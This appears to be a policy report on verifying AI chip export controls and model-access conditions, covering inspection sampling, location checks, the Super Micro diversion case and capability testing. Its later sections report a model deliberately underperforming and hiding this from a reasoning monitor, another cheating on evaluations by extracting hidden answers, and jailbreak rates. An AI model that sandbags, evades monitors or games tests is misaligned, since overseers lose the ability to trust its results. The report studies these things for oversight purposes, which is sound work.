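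But under the same guidance, unless there are red flags or an express requirement elsewhere in the regulations, an exporter has no duty to verify what its customer says and may repeat the customer's statements in its own filings. The ban on self-blinding applies to information that reaches the firm "in the normal course of business", so a firm that doesn't normally ask about tenants has no such information to block.

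That can make it unprofitable to ask. Suppose the supplier in the running example would earn $40 million on the sale and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, hardly a high probability, that the operator's customer files would reveal a breach and end the sale. Asking therefore has an expected cost of $8 million. If the supplier doesn't ask and sees nothing suspicious, it keeps the $40 million and can truthfully say that it did not know. The figures are invented, but the incentive exists whenever a firm can avoid a red flag by collecting less information, and it is strongest for the firms with the most to lose from the answer.

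BIS proposed changing the definition in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004). The new test would have been what a reasonable person in the exporter's position would conclude, and "more likely than not" would have replaced "high probability". Exporters would have been safe from penalties over red flags if they followed set steps and, before shipping, told BIS about the flags and how they had resolved them. BIS argued that the new wording would make little difference, since companies already treated anything more likely than not as highly probable. It withdrew the proposal in October 2006, citing public comments and its own review of the existing rules, according to Justia's *Industry and Security Bureau October 18, 2006* (2006). It therefore remains open to argument how probable a breach must be before an exporter "knows" of it.

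A reasonable-person test would not have removed the reward for collecting little information, because the reasonable person would have been judging from the same limited information. The November 2026 rule on remote access addresses how much is collected. A supplier needs the operator's customer checks to show that the supplier lacks knowledge. An operator's "declining or being unable" to provide enough information is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before shipping, according to the rule's text as quoted by National Law Review.

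In the invented example, the supplier that doesn't ask can no longer count on $40 million. It has no records to show that it lacked knowledge, so it must seek a licence or risk a violation. Asking therefore now looks like the better choice. The words "being unable" also cover an operator that has avoided learning about its own customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) already advises clients to screen the owners behind their customers and to write rights of audit, suspension and termination into contracts.

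The presumption addresses missing information but does much less about wrong information. If an operator's customer files are complete but false, the supplier can proceed unless something in them looks odd. The rule also doesn't specify how much information is "sufficient", and the supplier, which wants the sale, makes that judgement first.

BIS applied a similar rule to share ownership in 2025. An exporter that knew a foreign party had owners on the Entity List had to determine what percentage those owners held or, if it could not, obtain any licence the rules required. BIS suspended that provision from November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

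### Default, expiry and penalty

What happens if nobody signs often matters more than the certificate's wording. Under section 2378b, aid may flow "only during a period for which a certification" is in effect, so the aid stops if nobody certifies. The November rule has the opposite default in many places. A supplier can ship to a data centre in Germany, for example, without a licence unless it has knowledge that the site exceeds the limit. Once it has that knowledge, or the rule presumes it does because customer information is missing, it cannot ship unless BIS approves.

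Expiry limits how long an old statement can justify new releases. The President must renew the certificate on the Palestinian Authority within 90 days and then every six months, or send Congress a report on why he cannot. It is unclear from the law whether the earlier certificate lapses on the day of that report, although renewal would be pointless if it did not. A restricted company could also use a lot of computing between two certificates six months apart. If it rented 3,000 H100s the day after one certificate and left the day before the next, it would have used about 540,000 chip-days, nearly twice as many as the 30-day training run described earlier.

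A deadline is binding only until the agency that set it changes it. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips from foreign factories fall under its controls unless the exporter can overcome that presumption, and the conditions for doing so included a deadline of 13 April 2026. BIS (2026) moved the deadline to the end of December in a rule scheduled for publication on 9 April.

Notice gives others a chance to object. Congress must receive 15 days' notice before aid goes to the Palestinian Authority, and the President must report within 10 days after a waiver how the recipients will spend the money. For chips, advance notice would be far more useful than a later report, because the hardware is hard to recover. Publication increases the number of people who might spot an error. Bush ordered his 2007 determination published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Export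 filings, by contrast, stay confidential for commercial and national security reasons, as Avellar and Grunewald explain, so a journalist who knows who rents the servers usually cannot check that against what the exporter told the government.

Who signs a certificate affects what the signer knows and what penalty a false statement carries. The President signs under section 2378b and the Secretary of State under section 2378c-1, and both depend on what their staff tell them. Section 2378b sets no penalty for a false certificate, but exporters face stricter rules. The regulation in Chan Robles' *Title 15* bans any "false or misleading representation, statement, or certification" to BIS, whether made directly or "indirectly through any other person". The ban would seem to cover an operator that lies to a supplier, knowing that the supplier will pass the lie on. ArentFox Schiff expects H200 licences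 to go to exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply", which suggests how seriously some lawyers take the risk of signing.

Penalizing false certificates also makes the weaker wordings more attractive. An exporter afraid to certify that the site is within the limit will prefer to certify that it knows of no breach, and a prosecutor would then have to prove that the exporter knew of one.

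### One doubtful tenant under four rules

Suppose that the site in the running example has a single questionable customer, which rents 2,000 of the 10,000 chips. The customer is registered outside the restricted countries, and no public register lists a Chinese shareholder. But a Chinese technology company has lent it most of its money, and the loan agreement, which nobody outside the two companies has seen, may give the lender control. The site is far over the limit if the lender has control, and otherwise restricted companies use none of its chips. An experienced reviewer reads the file and puts the probability of Chinese control at 60 per cent.

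| | The signer must state a fact | The signer must state what he or she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Shipment stops unless someone signs | "The site is within the limit." Nobody can honestly sign, so the chips stay. | "I know of no breach." Someone who does not regard 60 per cent as a high probability can sign, and the chips go. |
| Shipment goes ahead unless someone signs | "The site is over the limit." Nobody can honestly sign, so the chips go. | "I know of a breach." Only someone who does regard 60 per cent as a high probability can sign. Otherwise the chips go. |

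When the signer has to state a fact, the evidence is too weak to say whether a site is over the limit, so the default rule decides the outcome. In 100 such cases, a rule that stops shipment by default would block all 100, including about 40 lawful ones, while a rule that allows it would release all 100, including about 60 to sites over the limit. Which error is worse depends on the stakes. A lawful buyer can usually reapply with better papers, but a restricted company keeps any model it has already trained, so there is a good case for stopping large shipments by default.

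When signers must state what they know, the outcome depends mostly on how they interpret "high probability". A signer who gains from release can decide that a 60 per cent chance of a violation is not high. The signer can then, without lying, certify knowing of no violation where release requires a certificate, or decline to certify a violation where a certificate would block release. The chips ship in both cases.

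The November presumption takes much of that freedom away, because it depends on whether the operator has supplied enough information about who controls the customer. If the operator can't produce the loan agreement or some equally good evidence, the supplier is presumed to know of a breach, however likely or unlikely it would have judged one to be, and must resolve the doubt or apply for a licence. The operator then has a reason to demand the agreement from its tenant. Under a rule that let the chips ship while the doubt remained, it would have done better not to ask for the agreement.

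## Checking where chips are, who uses them and for what

To check on the 10,000 chips in the running example, BIS has to find out whether they are still at the site, who rents them and what the tenants do with them. Avellar and Grunewald sort ten methods under these three questions and think the United States could have all ten working within about a year. They rate a method as highly effective if a state-backed buyer, a company hiding behind intermediaries and a professional smuggler would all find it hard to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated evader can get round the method, and a low rating means even a moderately resourced evader can defeat it alone.

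| Question | Method | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Tracing export documents | Low | Relatively established | None |
| Location | On-site inspection | High | Established | High |
| Location | Video inspection by fixed camera | Medium | Relatively established | Some, for set-up only |
| Location | Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively established | Some |
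| Location | Random return requests | High | New | Some |
| Location | Delay-based location checks | High | New | None |
| User | Enhanced know-your-customer checks | Medium | Established | None |
| User | Audits of those checks | Medium | Relatively established | None |
| Use | Comparing declared use with line of business | Low | Relatively established | None |
| Use | Audits of the computing power provided to each customer | Medium | New | Some |

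The two researchers based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests. All three high ratings are for methods that locate chips. No method for checking users or uses is rated above medium, although the November 2026 limit on restricted companies depends entirely on who the users are.

### Papers and visits

The least intrusive way to check location is to read the paperwork. An auditor picks some chips at random and follows each one from the manufacturer to the data centre through contracts, bills of lading, transport logs and intake records. If the licence and the waybill both show 10,000 chips but the receiving warehouse logged 9,200, someone has to account for the other 800.

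A smuggler can remove the discrepancy by forging the intake record. Many chips also pass through a few large distributors to many more small resellers, whose files an American auditor can't easily get. Avellar and Grunewald therefore expect document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers.

An on-site inspector reads the serial numbers of a sample of chips and compares them with a list. A reliable list is hard to get. BIS has the quantities in licence applications and export filings, but these add up everything ever shipped to a buyer and don't show what is in the building now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though it does require logs and half-yearly reports from data centres it has approved in advance as "validated end users". At other sites, the inspector may have to work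 from the operator's own list.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips in the running example, 500 out of 10,000, have gone to China and left gaps in the racks. Each chip that the inspector picks at random has a 95 per cent chance of being there. The chance that 60 checks all find the chip in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap. Sixty checks would work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips if the same share were missing. If only 1 per cent of the chips were missing, the inspector would need 299 checks for the same confidence.

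Now suppose the operator fills the gaps with replicas, and a replica passes nine checks in ten. A random check then exposes the fraud only if it lands on a replica (probability 0.05) and the replica fails (0.1), which happens on average once in 200 checks. The probability that 60 checks expose the fraud is 1 − 0.995⁶⁰, or 26 per cent. To get back to 95 per cent, the inspector would need 598 checks, or a better way of examining each chip.

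Examining items more thoroughly is usually wiser than examining more of them, because the calculation assumes that each replica has an independent chance of failing. If the inspector only reads labels and every label is correct, all the replicas pass, and checking the whole hall finds no more than checking one rack.

Chips are typically installed eight to a server, and thieves take whole servers. An inspector who saves time by checking all 64 chips in eight servers has in effect made only eight independent checks. If 5 per cent of the servers are missing, the probability of detecting the loss falls to 34 per cent. The inspector should choose servers from all over the hall, without the operator's help.

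### Video and random returns

Video lets auditors inspect a site without travelling to it. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras monitor nuclear material. Alternatively, a member of staff can carry a camera through the hall while an auditor abroad gives directions, perhaps asking to see inside a particular rack.

The main worry is that the operator will replace the live video with a synthetic one. Auditors can make this harder by asking staff to hold up a code chosen on the spot, using cameras that sign their footage, and placing each fixed camera in view of another. But even genuine video mostly shows cases and labels, so a good physical replica could fool auditors without any fake video.

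Random return requests test possession more directly. BIS picks a serial number and gives the operator 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An operator whose chip is in Shenzhen would have to smuggle it back before the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald think the disruption would be small, since operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which found that about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year.

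By that measure, a site with 10,000 chips already replaces about 45 a year, and returning a sample of 60 would more than double the number it removes. BIS could lend replacements while it examined the chips. The embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a chip with a swapped serial number, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

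### Timing a chip's answer

A delay-based check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A landmark server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. This is a form of remote attestation, because only the chip with that key should be able to produce the signature. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 4 milliseconds allows at most 2 milliseconds of travel each way, so the chip is within about 400 km of the server.

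The true distance is usually shorter, because cables bend and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If signing takes 1 millisecond, only 3 milliseconds are left for travel and the limit falls to 300 km. A strict verifier should also allow for radio links, which carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond and would raise the original limit from 400 km to 600 km.

Whether 400 km is precise enough depends on where the site is. If a server in Kuala Lumpur received an answer within 4 milliseconds, that would rule out China, because a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 km away, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer over fibre. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that answered a server there within 4 milliseconds could still be in southern China. To rule that out, the verifier would need a faster answer or a second server.

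A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or someone who controls the network may be adding delay on purpose. An evader may also make a distant chip look nearer if the verifier estimates distance from typical internet speeds, which are slower than the physical limit. Anyone who takes over a landmark server or copies a chip's key can produce false answers. A chip that is in a crate or switched off can't answer, so the method can't follow a shipment until someone installs the chips.

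Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method highly, partly because it can run continuously without anyone entering the building. They report estimated costs of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. If the network covered a million chips, the servers would cost $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, which is trivial compared with the price of an H100. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100.

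On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its free location software, Fleet Intelligence, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software relies on data from the servers and on communication delays, according to EconoTimes (2026), *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*.

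TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program on each server that collects the data and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program works on three generations of chips, but only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, provide cryptographic proof that the hardware is genuine. The H100s in the running example belong to the older Hopper generation, so BIS would depend on reports from a program running on the operator's own servers.

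The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so the tool covers about 0.5 per cent of them if the two counts are comparable. Nvidia has given no timetable for the new requirement and hasn't explained how it will establish locations during a BIS audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has also disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. Nvidia plans physical inspections after delivery as well, which would mean looking for missing chips at companies that it hopes will buy more.

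Congress may soon make such checks mandatory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The committee's version would have the Commerce Department require location verification for exported AI chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

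Eastland, citing unnamed people in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill on 3 December. The Act had not become law by then, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the expected requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism". If inventory monitoring is enough by itself, an operator might comply by counting its own chips, which is weaker evidence than a timed response from each chip.

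All these methods start from chips or sites that BIS already knows about. Avellar and Grunewald write that international inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because they relied so heavily on visits to particular facilities. Undeclared chips pose a similar problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but that its separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 per cent of the total.

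### The Super Micro case

The March 2026 Super Micro indictment, mentioned earlier for its replica servers, charges Yih-Shyan Liaw (a co-founder of the company), Ruei-Tsang Chang (a manager in its Taiwan office) and Ting-Wei Sun (an outside broker) with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

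When Super Micro's own compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged thousands of these dummy servers where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases, then reused some of them for a later inspection by the Commerce Department. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates this staging to December 2025 and adds that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. The prosecutors describe an attempt to pass the inspection but don't say whether it succeeded.

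Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. No trial has tested the case against Liaw and Chang or established how many of the servers reached China.

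If the account is right, the surest check would have been to open a few boxes at random, plug in the servers and query the chips for their identities, which dummies could not have provided. Asking the group to return a randomly chosen chip would also have worked, unless it could have brought that chip back from China within two days. Reading more serial numbers would not have helped, because the group had taken the most trouble over the stickers. A scheduled video tour would have shown convincing boxes, but fixed cameras controlled by an auditor could have recorded the men with the hair dryer.

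A delay-based check would have worked less well than its high rating suggests. The buyer claimed the servers were in storage, and a stored chip can't respond, so getting no response would have matched the cover story. The check would have exposed the scheme only if the licence had required every chip to come online by a set date, or if the chips had responded from China.

Anyone tracing the documents would have found papers that the group had allegedly prepared to deceive the compliance staff. But someone could have asked how the buyer planned to run the servers. At an assumed $300,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion buys about 67,000 chips. They would need about 67 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. A genuine buyer would have a large power contract, or a very good reason to leave billions of dollars of fast-ageing hardware unused.

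### Who stands behind the customer

Finding the chips in the right building doesn't show who rents them. Quartz (2026) reported that in May 2026 BIS clarified that its licence requirement also covers subsidiaries of Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States, so a supplier can't rely on the customer's address.

An ordinary know-your-customer check collects a company's name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts. Avellar and Grunewald propose a fuller version for high-risk cases, such as orders that don't fit the buyer's business. The exporter would also collect the names of the directors and ultimate owners, each owner's percentage stake, the intended use and the addresses where the chips will run. It would then check all the names against the government's lists of restricted parties and search company filings for links to those parties,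 probably with commercial software.

Comparing names with a list catches only companies that are already on it, and a smuggler can register a new company in a few days. The search for links is more useful but depends on the available records. If the customer is owned by a holding company in a place with no public register, the software will find no link to China, just as it would for an innocent customer. A careful exporter demands proof from the customer when the record is missing, but one that wants the sale may take the result to mean that no link exists.

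A shallow audit of these checks confirms that the exporter has a completed form for each customer, while a thorough one picks some files at random and repeats the ownership search from independent sources to find any parent company the exporter missed. Avellar and Grunewald would also have BIS compare the forms with shipment records by computer, to flag any large customer with no form. Otherwise, an exporter could avoid scrutiny of a doubtful customer by not reporting it.

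Nvidia has already tightened its own vetting. According to Fusion Worldwide's *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers* (2026), a chip distributor's article relaying reports by the Financial Times and Reuters, more than half of Nvidia's Asian customers failed a first review and lost their approval to buy advanced chips. They could reapply with ownership documents and proof of a working data centre, which a company that only stores boxes would struggle to provide.

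The Information reported that Nvidia also demands neoclouds' customer lists before it allocates chips, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment on the report. If the report is right, Nvidia can look for restricted tenants before the chips leave, when it can still easily refuse the sale. Refusing currently loses Nvidia little revenue, because demand exceeds supply and another buyer will take the chips. It will be clearer how strict this vetting is when Nvidia has chips it can't sell, because refusing a buyer will then mean losing a sale.

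### What the chips are doing

The simplest check on use is to compare the workloads a customer declares with its type of business, which a reviewer looks up in company registers, annual reports and accounts. A small biology laboratory that wants thousands of chips should have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method low because a front company can choose a line of business, such as general AI services, that would explain almost any order.

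An audit of the computing power provided to each customer relies on records that the operator keeps for its own purposes. The operator uses its cluster logs and bills to estimate how many arithmetic operations each customer's chips performed, as in the earlier estimate for a 30-day training run. An auditor who assumes 40 per cent utilisation when the customer achieved 20 per cent overstates the number of operations by a factor of two. The November limit avoids this problem because it applies to the number of chips rather than the operations they perform.

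The auditor should also check that the bills account for the whole site. The 10,000 chips in the running example have 7.44 million chip-hours available in March. If the bills cover 5 million, but the electricity meter shows that the site ran close to full load all month, about 2.4 million chip-hours need an explanation. That is equivalent to nearly 3,300 chips running all month. The operator may have used those hours itself, or it may have sold them to a customer it hasn't disclosed.

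Customers can also stay below a limit by splitting their work between operators. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious patterns, as banks do to detect fraud. That would require competitors to share some information about their customers with one another.

These records measure how much computing took place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the tools that might show more than that and rates how close each is to being usable.

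| Tool | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud firms' billing and usage records | Usable now | Each firm sees only its own customers |
| Software that recognises AI training from activity patterns | Usable now if customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | It can't tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
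| Counters on the chip that meter its calculations | Needs research | No working prototype built for this purpose |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Among the least mature | It needs technology that doesn't yet exist in a form governments could rely on |

Software that recognises training has reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but most of its alarms could still be false, because most jobs at a data centre may not be training. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of job, it will correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs, so nearly three quarters of its alarms will be false. Even a correct alarm shows only that a customer is training a model, which is usually legal.

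Metering on the chip would remove the need to trust the operator's logs. Ansari describes one design that scatters 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each of which counts down an authorised allowance of calculations. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has performance counters, but they were designed for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had the feature. Chips exported today would be near the end of their useful lives by then.

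Workload attestation comes closest to checking the work itself. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the hardware isolates a program from everyone, including the machine's owner. As the program loads, the hardware computes and signs a digital fingerprint of its code. A verifier compares the fingerprint with those of programs it has already examined, and a match shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that program. The H100 already offers such a mode.

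The fingerprint identifies the training code but not the data, and the same code can train a model on cooking videos or on drone footage. A verifier could ask for a fingerprint of the data as well, but would then need some way to know what the data contained, and few companies will hand over their training data to a foreign government. Attestation also covers only the chips that take part, and the tenant may be doing something else on the rest. The isolation also helps a tenant hide what it is doing, because it stops the operator that is meant to supervise the tenant from seeing its work.

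Inspectors can also repeat part of a declared training run. The developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training, and an inspector reruns a randomly chosen stretch to check whether training from one copy produces the next. Koopmanschap and Barten list such reruns among the ways to catch false declarations after the fact. The inspector needs the developer's code and data, and can't rerun training that was never declared. Ruling out undeclared runs still requires accounting for every chip-hour, as in the March example.

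Use is harder to verify than location, and better hardware won't change that. A chip is in only one place at a time, and because no signal travels faster than light, the chip's reply time limits how far away it can be. No similar physical limit ties a calculation to its purpose. A company can train a model as an ordinary coding assistant and let a military laboratory use it a year later, and the training records would be accurate and show nothing suspicious.

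Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need much computing power. A limit on the amount used could miss them. But large-scale training takes many chips for weeks, so an auditor with the bills and the electricity meter readings has a fair chance of noticing it.

### What BIS can do itself

BIS has little capacity for any of this. Avellar and Grunewald blame a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and say it is unclear how systematically the bureau does even the document reviews it already has the power to do. The $450 million the administration requested for fiscal year 2027 would have to pay for the whole bureau, which licenses many kinds of dual-use goods besides chips.

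Inspections use up staff quickly, as some invented but modest figures show. Suppose that BIS wants to visit 400 data centres twice a year. If each visit takes two officers a week, including travel and the report, and officers work 45 weeks a year, the programme needs 36 full-time officers. Their visits would show where each site's chips were on only two days a year. Reading tenants' contracts and finding out who owns the tenants would take more people with different skills. One suspect company can occupy investigators for months. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, did so before the case went to the Justice Department.

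Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use the cheap methods everywhere and the expensive ones selectively. Delay-based checks would run all the time, video would provide periodic confirmation, and officers would travel only to high-risk sites or in response to an anomaly. This makes sense as long as some visits remain random. If officers go only where the automatic checks raise an alarm, they will never visit an operator that has learned to satisfy those checks.

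The plan also leaves much of the routine work to companies that profit from the sales, or to private auditors that BIS has not yet accredited. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the document review on a new BIS platform. BIS would first have to build that platform and the central register of chips and their owners needed for random return requests.

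## Checking conditions on access to models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can log every request, so it learns far more about its customers' work than a chip exporter does. But many conditions on models concern things that logs don't record, such as what the model could do for someone who hasn't asked yet.

A condition may apply to the model (it lacks a dangerous capability), its safeguards (they block misuse), its users (someone has vetted who they are and what they want) or its developer (it keeps the weights secure and contains the model during tests).

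| Condition on | Example | Main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It can't find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided | Capability tests | Whether better prompts, better tools or more attempts would succeed |
| Its safeguards | It refuses to help with cyberattacks | Attempts to get round the safeguards | Methods that no tester has tried |
| Its users | Only vetted security teams have access | Identity checks and usage logs | Who is really using the account, and why |
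| Its developer | Nobody outside can copy the weights, and test agents can't reach the internet | Access to the developer's sites and systems | Flaws that nobody has found, and changes after the visit |

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, so a certificate that the model lacked some capability would be true of both or false of both. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Preventing misuse therefore depends mainly on the safeguards for Fable 5 and on the choice of users for Mythos 5.

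### What a capability test can show

A tester needs only one genuine success to prove that a model can do something. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, built a working attack on a hardened browser. Opening an HTML file let the attack escape the browser's protective sandbox and run commands on the computer. Another expert can open the same file to check that the attack works, and no number of later failures would disprove the capability.

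High scores also need checking. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because the model's training data may have included these flaws. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws during the test.

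Failure supports a much weaker claim. Suppose a model fails a task 100 times out of 100. A model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would produce that result in about one in 20 such tests, so the tester can't confidently put the true rate much below 3 per cent. An attacker who made 100 attempts with such a model would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers may also try things that the tester did not. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on what a model can do, because more prompting, further training or longer runs might reveal more capability. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

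OpenAI checked whether it would notice if Astra did badly on purpose. It told the model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and the score fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught the deception on fewer than 11 per cent of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The monitor caught the deception on nearly all such questions for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can hide what it knows when told to, but doesn't show whether it does so unprompted.

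A rule-maker can allow for this weakness by making the developer prove that the capability is absent. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company confirmed them on 1 September. Strong safeguards would have become compulsory on 7 August under a rule that requires them unless the developer can rule out the capability, but only on 1 September under a rule that waits for proof that the capability exists. Under the second rule, a developer could delay the safeguards by not looking for proof.

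### One set of results, opposite certificates

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

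Suppose a rule allowed general release only for models with a time horizon under 40 hours, a normal working week. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol qualified would depend on how the certifier treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval | Under 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No |
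| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable | No |

More than one of these readings is defensible. A model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, and that is a good reason to count the attempt as a failure. But finding and exploiting a flaw in a test also takes skill, and a government worried about cyberattacks may care about that skill. A developer that wants its model released can cite the 11.3 hours and METR's standard method, while a rival or a regulator can cite the 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement.

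METR still judged that the model did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR's most reassuring conclusion therefore depended partly on evidence from the company whose model it was testing.

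Evaluators face a similar choice when scoring refusals. On a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological threats, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the expert benchmark of 80 per cent. But it refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 90 per cent. OpenAI used the higher figure, although it was less convenient for the company, and treated Astra as High in biology, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help with a known threat.

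### Testing the safeguards

Testers check safeguards by trying to get round them. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also uses separate filters and account monitoring, which should stop some of the attempts that the model lets through.

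Anthropic says that before Fable 5's launch, its own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant. If so, a certificate that the safeguards "block misuse" would, read strictly, be false for every model. An honest signer can certify that named testers attacked the safeguards for a stated time and found nothing above a stated severity, which is more informative than "I know of no breach".

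Capability tests also need a model's safeguards switched off, while safeguard tests need them on. According to OpenAI, UK AISI switched off the model's cyber filters for one evaluation to measure its underlying cyber capabilities. The results can't show whether the filters would have stopped a customer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also ran its capability tests of Astra without the filters that OpenAI uses in production. An official who relies on an outside test therefore has to know which version of the model the testers had.

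#### Why the government suspended Fable 5

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was about which condition the model had to meet. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the government's order as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. According to Anthropic, the letter it received gave no details of the government's concern, and officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards.

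Anthropic then tried the tasks in the Amazon researchers' report on other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Fable 5 had failed if the condition was that nobody could bypass its safeguards, but the report did not show a failure if the condition was only that the model gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the second reading, though anyone with the report and access to the other models could repeat its comparison.

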